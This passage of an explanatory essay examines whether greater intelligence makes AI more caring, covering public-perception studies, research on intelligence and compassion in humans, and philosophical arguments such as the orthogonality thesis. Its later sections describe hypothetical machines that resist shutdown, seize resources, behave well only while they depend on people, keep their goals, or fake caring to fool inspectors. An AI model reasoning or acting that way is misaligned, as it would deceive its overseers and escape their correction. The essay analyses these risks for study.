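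In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people how the breakthrough would change the agent, on a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". The expected increase in competence had an effect size of 1.25 standard deviations for both agents. For motivation, it was 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom, a negligible difference. So the effect was larger for AI when people rated the agent before and after the change, but not when they estimated the change directly.

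People can reasonably expect a more capable machine to know more about moral norms. Expecting it to care more is a stronger claim, and participants made it even after reading that intelligence meant only being good at achieving goals. The fairness question, one of three about motivation, may have exaggerated this expectation a little, because it asked partly whether the agent would be unbiased and impartial, and a completely indifferent machine could be impartial. The other two questions asked about helping and avoiding harm, which are harder to do without something like concern.

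Participants might have assumed that an agent with one good quality had others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains everything, because a halo effect alone should have raised ratings of competence and motivation about equally and made the agent seem safer. Instead, competence ratings rose more than motivation ratings, and danger ratings did not follow the same pattern.

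### More moral and no less dangerous

The table shows how higher intelligence affected the ratings of OmegaAI in the five main studies.

| Study | Morality | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| High or low general intelligence (695 people) | Higher | No effect |
| General intelligence raised by a breakthrough (739) | Higher | No fall |
| High or low ability to achieve goals (353) | Higher competence and motivation | No effect |
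| Ability to achieve goals raised by a breakthrough (362) | Higher competence and motivation | Slightly lower (−0.17 standard deviations), on weak evidence |
| Same breakthrough, with direct questions about change (365) | Higher competence and motivation expected | Higher danger expected (0.46 standard deviations) |

Higher intelligence made an AI seem more dangerous in three of the pilot studies as well. An intelligent Tom seemed less dangerous than an unintelligent one in the first study, but a Tom who had suddenly become brilliant seemed more dangerous than before.

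People can expect a smarter machine to be both more moral and more dangerous without contradicting themselves, because danger depends on what an agent can do as well as what it wants. You might hire a brilliant locksmith because she seems honest, and still know that she could get into every house on the street. Myers and Everett similarly propose that higher intelligence makes an agent seem more dangerous by increasing its capacity for harm, but less dangerous by increasing its apparent good will. Which effect is stronger could then depend on a study's wording.

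The last study gives this explanation some support. Participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, though the relationship was fairly weak. Those who expected a larger increase in moral competence did not tend to expect less danger. Once Myers and Everett took motivation into account, they even expected the agent to become slightly less trustworthy, which makes sense if they had someone like the con artist in mind.

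However, these are averages over many people, so some participants may have expected a kind superintelligence and others a dangerous one, with few expecting both. The weak relationship between motivation and danger is consistent with this, but also with many participants expecting both.

The results worry Myers and Everett, who describe a "moral illusion" of intelligence, in which people think that a smarter AI is automatically a better one and so see less need for safety work. They also think people look for danger mainly in cruel intentions, and could overlook a machine that does harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. The danger ratings are a little reassuring, since participants who expected OmegaAI to become more moral did not, on average, conclude that it was safe.

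### How cold does the public expect AI to be?

People seem to expect machines to lack feelings. Few Americans surveyed by Nader and colleagues thought that AI could feel emotion, and participants in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* rated a robot as having very little capacity for experience. But no study described here found that people expect intelligence itself to make a machine less concerned about others. The experiments by Myers and Everett suggest the opposite, so it would be a mistake to say that the public generally expects smarter machines to be colder.

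Still, people can expect a smarter machine to show more concern without expecting it to show much. In the breakthrough studies, OmegaAI began with very low intelligence, and people may have given it low moral ratings because a machine that can do almost nothing cannot be moral. A brilliant OmegaAI could get much higher ratings and still seem colder than a person.

The method has other limits. Participants read short descriptions of an imaginary machine, and they might react differently to an AI they had used. They answered only one question about morality in each of the first two main studies, and only one each about trust and danger in all five. A breakthrough also sounds like good news, and one pilot study went further by describing the AI's intelligence through its success in vaccine research, which may have made it seem benevolent. Myers and Everett used more general descriptions afterwards.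 People who rated an agent twice could probably guess that the researchers were studying the change, but this cannot explain the results of the studies in which each person saw only one version.

Participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it ethical. Myers and Everett think this is less likely in the breakthrough studies, where the text attributed the change only to an advance in intelligence, but someone who had used a polite chatbot might have assumed it anyway.

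People in other countries could have different expectations, and so could the same people if the intelligence belonged to an enhanced human instead of a machine. Myers and Everett cite earlier work by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence in humans with technologically enhanced brains with immorality, and saw those humans as less human. Myers and Everett suggest that people find altering a human brain unnatural, an objection that hardly applies to a machine.

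## Are more intelligent people less compassionate?

People may guess how a brilliant machine would treat them from what they believe about brilliant people. Two popular beliefs about such people conflict. One is that they are cold, with an intellect that leaves no room for other people's feelings. Psychologists who study callous personalities call a version of this the "evil genius" hypothesis. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) cite Hannibal Lecter as an example from films. They also cite the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote one of the first detailed descriptions of psychopathy in 1941 and credited psychopaths with "good intelligence".

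In October 2026 the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh wrote in Arab News that, in his opinion, the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and he asked whether a superintelligent machine might be kind too. He said he was not using the usual definition of intelligence, but he did not give his own. If kindness is part of it, his claim is true by definition, and we can't learn from it whether people who are merely good at solving problems are kind.

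### Gifted children

Thompson used to chair a committee for gifted families at Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In *Solace* (2025), he makes a more detailed case that children with the highest IQs, about one in 10,000, care unusually deeply about justice and other people. He expects the same of superintelligent machines.

Some of Thompson's evidence comes from Lewis Terman, who began following more than 1,500 gifted children in the 1920s. On tests of trustworthiness and moral stability, Terman's nine-year-olds scored about as well as typical 14-year-olds. Thompson also cites Miraca Gross, who gave exceptionally gifted children the Defining Issues Test, which measures how people reason about moral dilemmas. Two boys with IQs of 163 and 170 scored 48 and 50, compared with averages of 28.7 for high-school students and 44.1 for university students.

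These tests mostly measure moral competence rather than motivation, and a clever child may guess which answers look trustworthy. Thompson also reports kind behaviour, such as gifted children defending classmates from teasing or rescuing injured animals, but many other children do these things too.

Thompson treats Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as an exception. Kaczynski had an IQ of 167 and killed three people with bombs, and Thompson suggests that a traumatic hospital stay in infancy disrupted his ethical development. That may be true, but if every cruel genius is explained as a kind one who was damaged, no case could count against the theory.

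Systematic research gives Thompson less support than his examples suggest. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, reviewed 240 articles on traits such as anxiety, depression and emotional intelligence. They found no profile that consistently separated gifted children from others, though the differences they found often favoured the gifted. Very few of the studies covered highly gifted children, the group that interests Thompson most, so little is known about them.

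### Intelligence and callousness

Psychologists have tested the evil genius hypothesis by giving ordinary adults an intelligence test and a measure of one of the dark triad traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They also considered the opposite idea, that less intelligent people manipulate others because they cannot succeed respectably. The results supported neither idea. The average correlations between the traits and intelligence were between −.05 and .03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

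O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues think this could have biased the results, since one of the most popular measures of psychopathy was made for prisoners. When they pooled 105 correlations from 27,094 people, they found a correlation of −.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. For antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on behaviour, the correlation was −.13.

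The largest of these reviews, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), covers 143 studies. Intelligence correlated −.08 with psychopathy and .02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism. The impulsive, law-breaking side of psychopathy was associated with slightly lower intelligence, while superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to it. The small negative correlation may therefore have more to do with impulsiveness and crime than with coldness. The three reviews share many studies, so their results are not independent.

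Michels obtained the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in total, and found a correlation of −.32 between psychopathy and intelligence when he combined them, compared with around −.1 in most of the separate data sets. He suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship, but combining different groups can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Michels considers the average of more than 100 correlations more credible.

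In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found correlations with IQ of −.20 for narcissism and −.24 for sadism among 701 people, but only −.02 for Machiavellianism. They could not explain why their results differed from those of the earlier reviews. Even if the larger correlations are right, they contradict the image of the cold genius, because they mean more intelligent people are less callous on average.

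The relationship could also be curved. O'Boyle and colleagues wondered whether a moderate amount of callousness might go with above-average intelligence. Michels tested this in his sample of 966 people and found that a curve explained the data hardly any better than a straight line.

### Intelligence and compassion

Someone who is not callous may still do little for others, so it is better to measure compassion directly. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined results on many personality traits and found a correlation of .21 between general mental ability and compassion, or .26 after correcting for imprecise tests.

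Other results in the same collection do not fit the idea that more intelligent people are more compassionate, though this one seems to be good evidence for it. Agreeableness, a broad trait that includes both compassion and politeness, had a correlation of −.01 with general mental ability. Nurturance, which might be expected to resemble compassion, had a correlation of .02. Stanek and Ones also found a correlation of −.05 between compassion and fluid ability, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge.

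The figure of .21 for compassion comes from only 17 results covering 357,568 people, or about 21,000 people per result, while the 29 results on nurturance averaged fewer than 400 people each. Larger samples count for more in these averages, so one or two very large studies may have largely determined the compassion figure. Even so, none of these results suggests that intelligent people are much less compassionate. The best support for the idea of the evil genius is a correlation of .15 between fluid ability and Machiavellianism, but it comes from only three results totaling 1,070 people.

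Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, found a stronger positive relationship. They gave 759 Chinese university students a test of fluid ability that involved completing patterns of shapes, along with questionnaires on empathy and on prosocial behaviour, such as listening to friends' complaints or supporting relatives who felt low. Intelligence correlated at .30 with empathy and .29 with prosocial behaviour, and the results were similar after they adjusted for factors such as sex and parents' education.

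A high empathy score does not necessarily mean more compassion, because the score combined taking other people's perspectives, imagining oneself in stories, concern for others and distress at their suffering.

Self-reports also show only how people see themselves or want to appear, and intelligent students may be better at working out which answers make a good impression. Carelessness could also produce a positive correlation. The average prosocial score was well above the middle of the scale, so a student who answered everything at random would tend to score low on both intelligence and kindness. Guo and colleagues removed invalid responses, but they may have missed some careless ones.

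Guo and colleagues also measured mindfulness, or habitual attention to the present moment, and expected it to strengthen the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behaviour. Instead, the relationship was positive among less mindful students and negative among the most mindful. They suggest that calmly accepting the present may make people less inclined to change it. Because the result contradicts their prediction, other researchers would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

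Behaviour would be better evidence. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, after allowing for income, wealth, education, health and personality. But Guo and colleagues point out that intelligent people may help because they see the long-term value of a good reputation, or because they can more easily recover what they give away.

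### How much these correlations tell you about a person

One way to understand a correlation is to ask how often it would let you guess right. Suppose intelligence and compassion both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r* (technically, a joint normal distribution). The chance that someone above the median in intelligence is also above the median in compassion is then

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

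To see why, let *X* be a person's intelligence, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let *Z* be everything else that affects compassion and is unrelated to intelligence. Compassion, also in standard deviations from the average, is then *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*. If you plot each person as a point, with *X* across and *Z* up, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. People above the median in intelligence are in the right half of the cloud, which spans an angle of π. Those also above the median in compassion are in a wedge of that half, with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

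With a correlation of .05, the chance is about 52%, little better than a coin toss. With a correlation of .30, it is about 60%. The table applies the formula to some of the results above.

| Trait and source | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that someone above the median in intelligence is above it on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (Michels, main result) | −.08 | 48% |
| Psychopathy (Michels, seven combined data sets) | −.32 | 40% |
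| Narcissism (Erceg and colleagues) | −.20 | 44% |
| Compassion, with general mental ability (Stanek and Ones) | .21 | 57% |
| Compassion, with fluid ability (Stanek and Ones) | −.05 | 48% |
| Self-reported empathy (Guo and colleagues) | .30 | 60% |

Small correlations could matter more at the extremes. If the same model held for Thompson's one child in 10,000, a correlation of .05 would give that child a 57% chance of being above the median in compassion, and a correlation of .30 would make it 88%. But hardly anyone in these studies is that intelligent, so nobody knows whether the relationship holds at that level.

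### Thinking about people and thinking about things

One brain-imaging experiment seems at first to support the idea that highly intelligent people are cold. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, scanned 45 students while they solved social and mechanical problems. For the social problems, students read a story about someone with a false belief, or watched a conversation in which two people misunderstood each other, and then answered a question about what someone in it believed or felt. For the mechanical problems, they answered questions about physics demonstrations and written puzzles.

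Jack and colleagues found that the social problems reduced activity in brain areas used for mechanical reasoning, and vice versa, whether the problems were presented as text or video. Even when the students were resting, one set of areas tended to be less active when the other was more active, which suggests that the conflict comes from the brain and not just from the tasks. They concluded that people cannot fully engage both ways of thinking at the same time.

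When Case Western Reserve University announced the study, it asked how a chief executive could fail to foresee the public reaction to a cost-cutting decision, and suggested that analytical thinking represses our ability to appreciate how such decisions hurt people. That suggestion goes further than the experiment, which tested only cognitive empathy. The students did not have to help anyone or decide whether to harm anyone.

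More importantly, even if people can't reason about a technical problem and empathize at the same moment, those who are better at one need not be worse at the other. Someone could be excellent at physics in the morning and good at comforting a friend in the afternoon. According to the university's own account, the resting brain cycles between the two networks, and healthy adults engage the one a task requires. A person who spent nearly all day on technical problems might think about other people less, but because of how they spent their time, not because of their intelligence.

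### Cooperation in repeated games

Economists have studied what intelligent people do when they can gain by exploiting someone. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided participants into groups of higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar. Members of the same group played games in pairs. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 12 and the other gets 50. The pair play for an unknown number of rounds, so a player who betrays a cooperative partner gains two points immediately but may lose 23 in every later round.

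In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. Proto and colleagues relate this partly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Earlier research had found that people with lower intelligence scores more often neglect a rule even when they can state it. A player may similarly forget the long-term plan and take the two points. Agreeableness, which in their questionnaire included altruism, had only a temporary effect.

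Real groups show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments at American colleges, in which cooperation was 5–8% higher for every additional 100 points in a college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. But even a completely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in a repeated game, so the players could have cooperated without caring about their partners.

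A game that people play only once is more revealing. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. The second player had nothing to gain by returning money. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to partners who had trusted them but less to partners who had not. This looks more like fairness than simple kindness, but self-interest alone can't easily explain it.

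Intelligence can also make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players were less willing to trust less able partners. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and the more intelligent players tried to force their own choice. So the good results in groups of similar people may not carry over to unequal partners.

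### Scientists and the Nazis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from history that intelligence and good goals go together. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to end slavery. He also describes the Second World War as a test of the orthogonality thesis. In his view, most academics who became Nazis were second-rate and resented better scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideology. He thinks the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted more intelligent people.

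Aaronson thinks that intelligence without goodness is possible but unusual, and that it would normally take some effort to produce. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions to the usual link between the two, and accepts that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips.

His examples are a weak test even of this modest claim. He doesn't count how many able academics supported or opposed the Nazis, and he could have chosen counterexamples such as Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, two Nobel laureates in physics who supported Hitler early on. He also dismisses Martin Heidegger as just the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. If he judges people's work partly by their politics, he will find that good thinkers had good politics whether or not the two are linked.

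The Nazis also influenced the comparison by driving Jewish academics out of German universities. Several of the Allied scientists on Aaronson's list, including Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, were refugees, and people don't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that persecutes them. The expulsions left jobs for less able academics who were willing to support the regime, which could explain why many of its professors were mediocre. And the Allies won for many other reasons, with the help of Stalin's Soviet Union, so the war is a poor test of whether the more moral side prevails.

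Aaronson's point about education is stronger, but it has another explanation. A reply to him in the LessWrong discussion *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and that most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. A person who already dislikes suffering may oppose slavery after learning what it involves, but the same facts might not move someone who never minded suffering. In a comment Aaronson called "very well-said", one of his readers made the related point that evolution gave humans both empathic and competitive drives, whereas engineers will choose an AI's drives.

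### Where human concern comes from

Many biologists trace human concern to parental care and life in groups. Human babies are helpless for years, so parents who found a baby's cries distressing and wanted to stop them would have had more surviving children. These feelings could then extend to relatives, friends and other people's children. Group life also favored caring, because people who shared food and defended one another did better than those who lived alone, and others avoided anyone known for cheating.

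In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans. On his account, instinct supplies concern for others, and intelligence extends and organises it. He added that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would be as intelligent as we are, but their conscience would be very different from ours.

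Evolution also gave people less attractive motives. Rafizadeh points out that humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal competition, and that an AI need not inherit their desire for dominance. He is right, but by the same argument an AI need not inherit their kindness. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI's motives could be less humanlike than an alien's, because an alien would presumably have evolved and might care about food, injury or its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group. Some researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, therefore want to give machines something like a mother's concern for her baby.

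Everyone in the studies above, including the people who scored highest for psychopathy, belongs to a species with this history. The studies compare more and less intelligent humans, so they cannot show how intelligence would affect compassion in a mind that never had parents, children or a group to belong to.

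## Does intelligence by itself bring concern for others?

Philosophers approach this question by asking which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If intelligence necessarily brought concern for others, nobody could build a highly intelligent machine that was indifferent to them.

### The orthogonality thesis

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man may work out that a bridge is unsafe, but he stays off it only because he doesn't want to fall. Hume concluded that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched need not be reasoning badly. But he thought people naturally share one another's feelings, and that morality grows out of this sympathy. On his view, a being that reasoned perfectly but had no such feelings would not be moved to care about others.

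In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim about machines, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, treating intelligence and goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph. A superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

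Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. To show how little this includes, he uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day, and would presumably schedule his operations accordingly. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at planning.

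The thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate whoever holds them. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might never form the belief.

The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) therefore calls the thesis false if taken literally and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

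Armstrong supports this by working out what denying it would imply. Suppose no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips. Then a society that tried to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and no kind of training or evolution could produce one. Nor could a human society devote itself to making paperclips, because the society would itself be an intelligent agent with that goal. This last claim seems plainly false, given what people will do for money or under threat.

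He also describes a way to build such an agent from two machines. One is what he calls an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. The other is simpler and has the goal of making paperclips. It queries the oracle about each possible action and chooses the one that would yield the most paperclips, so together they are a superintelligent paperclip maker. A critic could object that any machine able to answer such questions would have goals of its own and might refuse to help, but the critic would then have to explain why the ability to predict requires those goals.

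### What the thesis leaves open

Bostrom and Armstrong make claims about what could exist, but readers often take them to be saying what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the name "orthogonality thesis", because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". It argues that people move from the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to the much stronger claim that one is likely, which exaggerates the danger.

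Intelligence and kindness could go together in most minds even if every combination of the two were possible, just as an Olympic runner could smoke, though few do. The weak correlations found in humans therefore do not contradict the thesis, and neither would Aaronson's argument about scientists and the Nazis, even if his evidence were better. Armstrong is partly responsible for the confusion. He begins with a list of scientists, from humanitarians such as Darwin to killers such as Ted Kaczynski, and takes it as a hint that intelligence has little influence on ethics. That is a claim about correlation, and a dozen or so famous names cannot support it.

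Under the thesis, a superintelligence could also be devoted to human welfare. Bostrom thinks people might build one deliberately, but that it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about the digits of pi. This claim about engineering is separate from the thesis, and he made it years before companies trained chat assistants on human writing. With that method, a machine that cares only about pi may be harder to produce than one with roughly human preferences.

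The post *Orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by a blogger called Beren that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would have to be completely general, which would take too many resources. Real systems will therefore specialise to some extent, so their abilities will suit some goals better than others. This may well be true, but specialising in finding profitable trades, for example, would not make a system care about people.

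### How an indifferent machine could do harm

The Moon is indifferent to people and does them no harm, but it has no goals. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, which he calls instrumental convergence.

A superintelligent machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to acquire more computers, invent better ones, and secure the electricity and land they need. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it had no fear of death, because it could not calculate while off. People use land and electricity too, and they are the ones who might switch it off. If the machine were powerful enough, it could do them terrible harm without malice, because its goal gives their welfare no weight.

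Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal might not make a machine safe. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to check its count. But this assumes that the machine wouldn't have to give up anything it values to do the extra checking.

He also says the incentive to acquire resources is weaker under some conditions. A machine without the technology to use more resources may not bother to collect them, and equally powerful rivals may already have taken the resources it would otherwise collect. While the pi machine depended on people for its electricity, it might behave very well, much as a selfish player cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without people.

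Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal. An agent protecting a paperclip factory would have to list everything that might go wrong, from termites to sunspots, plan for each of them, and work out how the plans would affect one another. He is right that no agent could finish this. But a company can see that money would be useful without listing everything that might go wrong, and so could a machine. The objection is a reason to doubt that a machine could become all-powerful, but a machine could still seek more power than people would like it to have.

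*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident before release that their system will be an exception.

### Would it change its goal?

A very intelligent machine would probably understand that people consider its goal callous. It might also be able to rewrite that goal, but whether it would depends on how it evaluates the change.

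Suppose an agent values only one thing, G, such as the number of paperclips in the world. It expects to achieve 1,000 units of G if it keeps this goal. If it came to care about people instead, it would spend much of its effort on them and expect only 600 units. The table also includes an invented figure for the benefit to people.

| Option | Expected units of G | Expected benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
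| Keep valuing only G | 1,000 | 0 |
| Come to care about people | 600 | 1,000 |

The agent decides using its current values, so it compares only the figures for G. It keeps its goal because 1,000 is more than 600. It may have estimated the benefit to people perfectly, and it may know that it would be glad of the change afterwards. Neither fact counts in favour of changing, because neither produces more G. Greater intelligence would make its estimates more accurate without giving it a reason to consider the last column.

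Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to start supporting the other team, since he might then join it and make his current team less likely to win.

The argument assumes that the agent has a single, settled goal. Suppose instead that it gives G a weight of 70% and people's welfare a weight of 30%, with both measured on the same scale. If it keeps these goals and goes on making paperclips as before, the result is worth 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 700. If it comes to care much more about people, the result is worth 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 720, so it makes the change. With a weight of only 25% for people's welfare, the totals would be 750 and 700, and it would not change. An agent with mixed goals can therefore choose to become kinder, but only if it already cares enough about people.

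Humans often have goals of this kind. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't yet care much about children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it. They may already want to be a parent, or to become someone who cares deeply about another person. A machine could likewise have the goal of becoming compassionate, though someone or something would first have to give it that goal. People are also often unsure what they want, and may change course because they understand their goals better.

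An agent that values only G might change its values if others rewarded the change. Suppose people can inspect its goals and refuse to trade with it while it cares only about paperclips, which leaves it with 400 units of G. If coming to care about people would get it 600, it has a reason to do so. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others could safely make deals with it.

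This works only if others can check that the change is real. The agent might be able to pretend to care instead, and achieve 1,000 units if it succeeded and none if someone caught it. Pretending would then achieve more on average than changing whenever its chance of success was above 60%. A more intelligent agent might be better at pretending, but its inspectors might also have better tools.

The argument also assumes that the agent controls its own goals. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers without needing its agreement, and early in training the model may have no settled goal to protect. Training could therefore give it concern for people or fail to. The goal-keeping argument would start to apply if the model came to understand its training and could influence the result. This gives developers a reason to be careful about the goals a model has before it gains that ability, but they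 can't use the argument to predict what those goals will be.

### Could moral knowledge be enough?

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) describe three ways greater intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. The machine might benefit from doing so, have a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think these are insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for them. Many philosophers have been more hopeful about the third, because they believe a mind that understood morality well enough would act on it.

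In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly chooses what they know to be worse. A man who drinks too much has misjudged how tonight's pleasure compares with tomorrow's misery, and if he knew, he would stop. If all wrongdoing is a mistake of this sort, a mind that made fewer mistakes would do less wrong.

This is most plausible when the wrongdoer is the one who suffers. To explain concern for others, Socrates also needs to show that harming someone else is bad for the person who does it. In the *Gorgias* he argues that it is, because injustice damages the soul. Even people who believe this about humans may doubt that it is true of a paperclip machine, since harming others would not stop it from making paperclips successfully.

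Immanuel Kant thought that morality applies to every rational being, whether human or not. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his own would be useless. Kant also imagines a man who has lost all sympathy for others through grief but still helps them out of duty. Kant admires this man more than one who helps because he enjoys it. So on Kant's account, a machine would not need affective empathy to be good.

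But Kant did not think that cleverness guarantees goodness. He remarks in the same book that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous, and in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he writes that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. Reason, in his sense, includes much more than the planning ability that Bostrom calls intelligence. A machine could have that ability without having reason, so Kant's view conflicts more directly with Hume's than with the orthogonality thesis.

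In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth tries to show that anyone who acts at all is committed to respecting others. In outline, his argument is as follows:

1. An agent acts for purposes that it considers good.
2. It cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must consider these necessary.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
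4. Its only basis for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have purposes too, so it must accept that they have the same right.

Armstrong reports that András Kornai, who writes about AI, considers Gewirth's argument a worthwhile starting point for work on machine morality. If Gewirth is right, any agent that mistreats others contradicts itself, and a superintelligence would almost certainly notice the contradiction.

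The third step is the doubtful one. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to take it. A paperclip machine could likewise need its freedom and defend it without claiming that anyone ought to respect it. Consistency would then require it to admit only that other agents need their freedom too, and a con artist could admit that without caring about his victims. Even if the machine did contradict itself, it might not mind. Bostrom points out that an agent has no general reason to correct inconsistent beliefs unless they harm it, for example by letting a bookmaker exploit it.

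Another argument combines moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, with motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate the one who makes them. If both are right, a superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts, since it would be odd for a mind that surpassed humans in physics and mathematics to learn nothing about ethics. It would then judge accordingly and be motivated to do what is right.

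Dung replies that this argument misunderstands what internalism implies. Internalists are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine predicted exactly which acts people will call wrong and explained why, but didn't care, an internalist could say that it, like the amoralist, repeats moral words without making moral judgements. This doesn't imply that the machine would change its behaviour. Bostrom makes the similar point that an agent might plan perfectly and still lack whatever it needs to grasp moral facts fully.

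Defenders of the argument would have to show that a machine without this deeper moral understanding would be worse at planning in general, and it is hard to see why it would be. Even a sincere moral judgement may not lead to action, because many internalists accept that other desires can outweigh the motivation it brings. Someone can judge that he ought to visit his aunt, feel some pull to go, and still stay at home to watch football.

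Even a machine that followed the moral facts might not be the compassionate machine most people hope for. Dung mentions the possibility that the morally best act would be to end the human species, and suggests that in that case people arguably should not resist.

### An intelligence that questions its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue without relying on moral facts that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. Their claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Their claim that any level of intelligence could go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two together support the conclusion that AI threatens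 human survival.

They argue that a being with general intelligence could reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. To rule this out for a superintelligence, one would have to say that it could not reflect on its goals, that it could but never would, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the revision. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so it would be strange if a far more capable mind could not. Purely instrumental intelligence, by contrast, already exists in programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go far better than any human. It has no information about anything beyond the game and poses no threat to anyone.

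Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be able to examine its goal, see that the goal was morally bad, and change it, as Müller and Cannon describe. But he argues that in most situations it would have no reason to, because the change would produce less of what it wanted, just as a chess champion can lose on purpose but rarely has a reason to.

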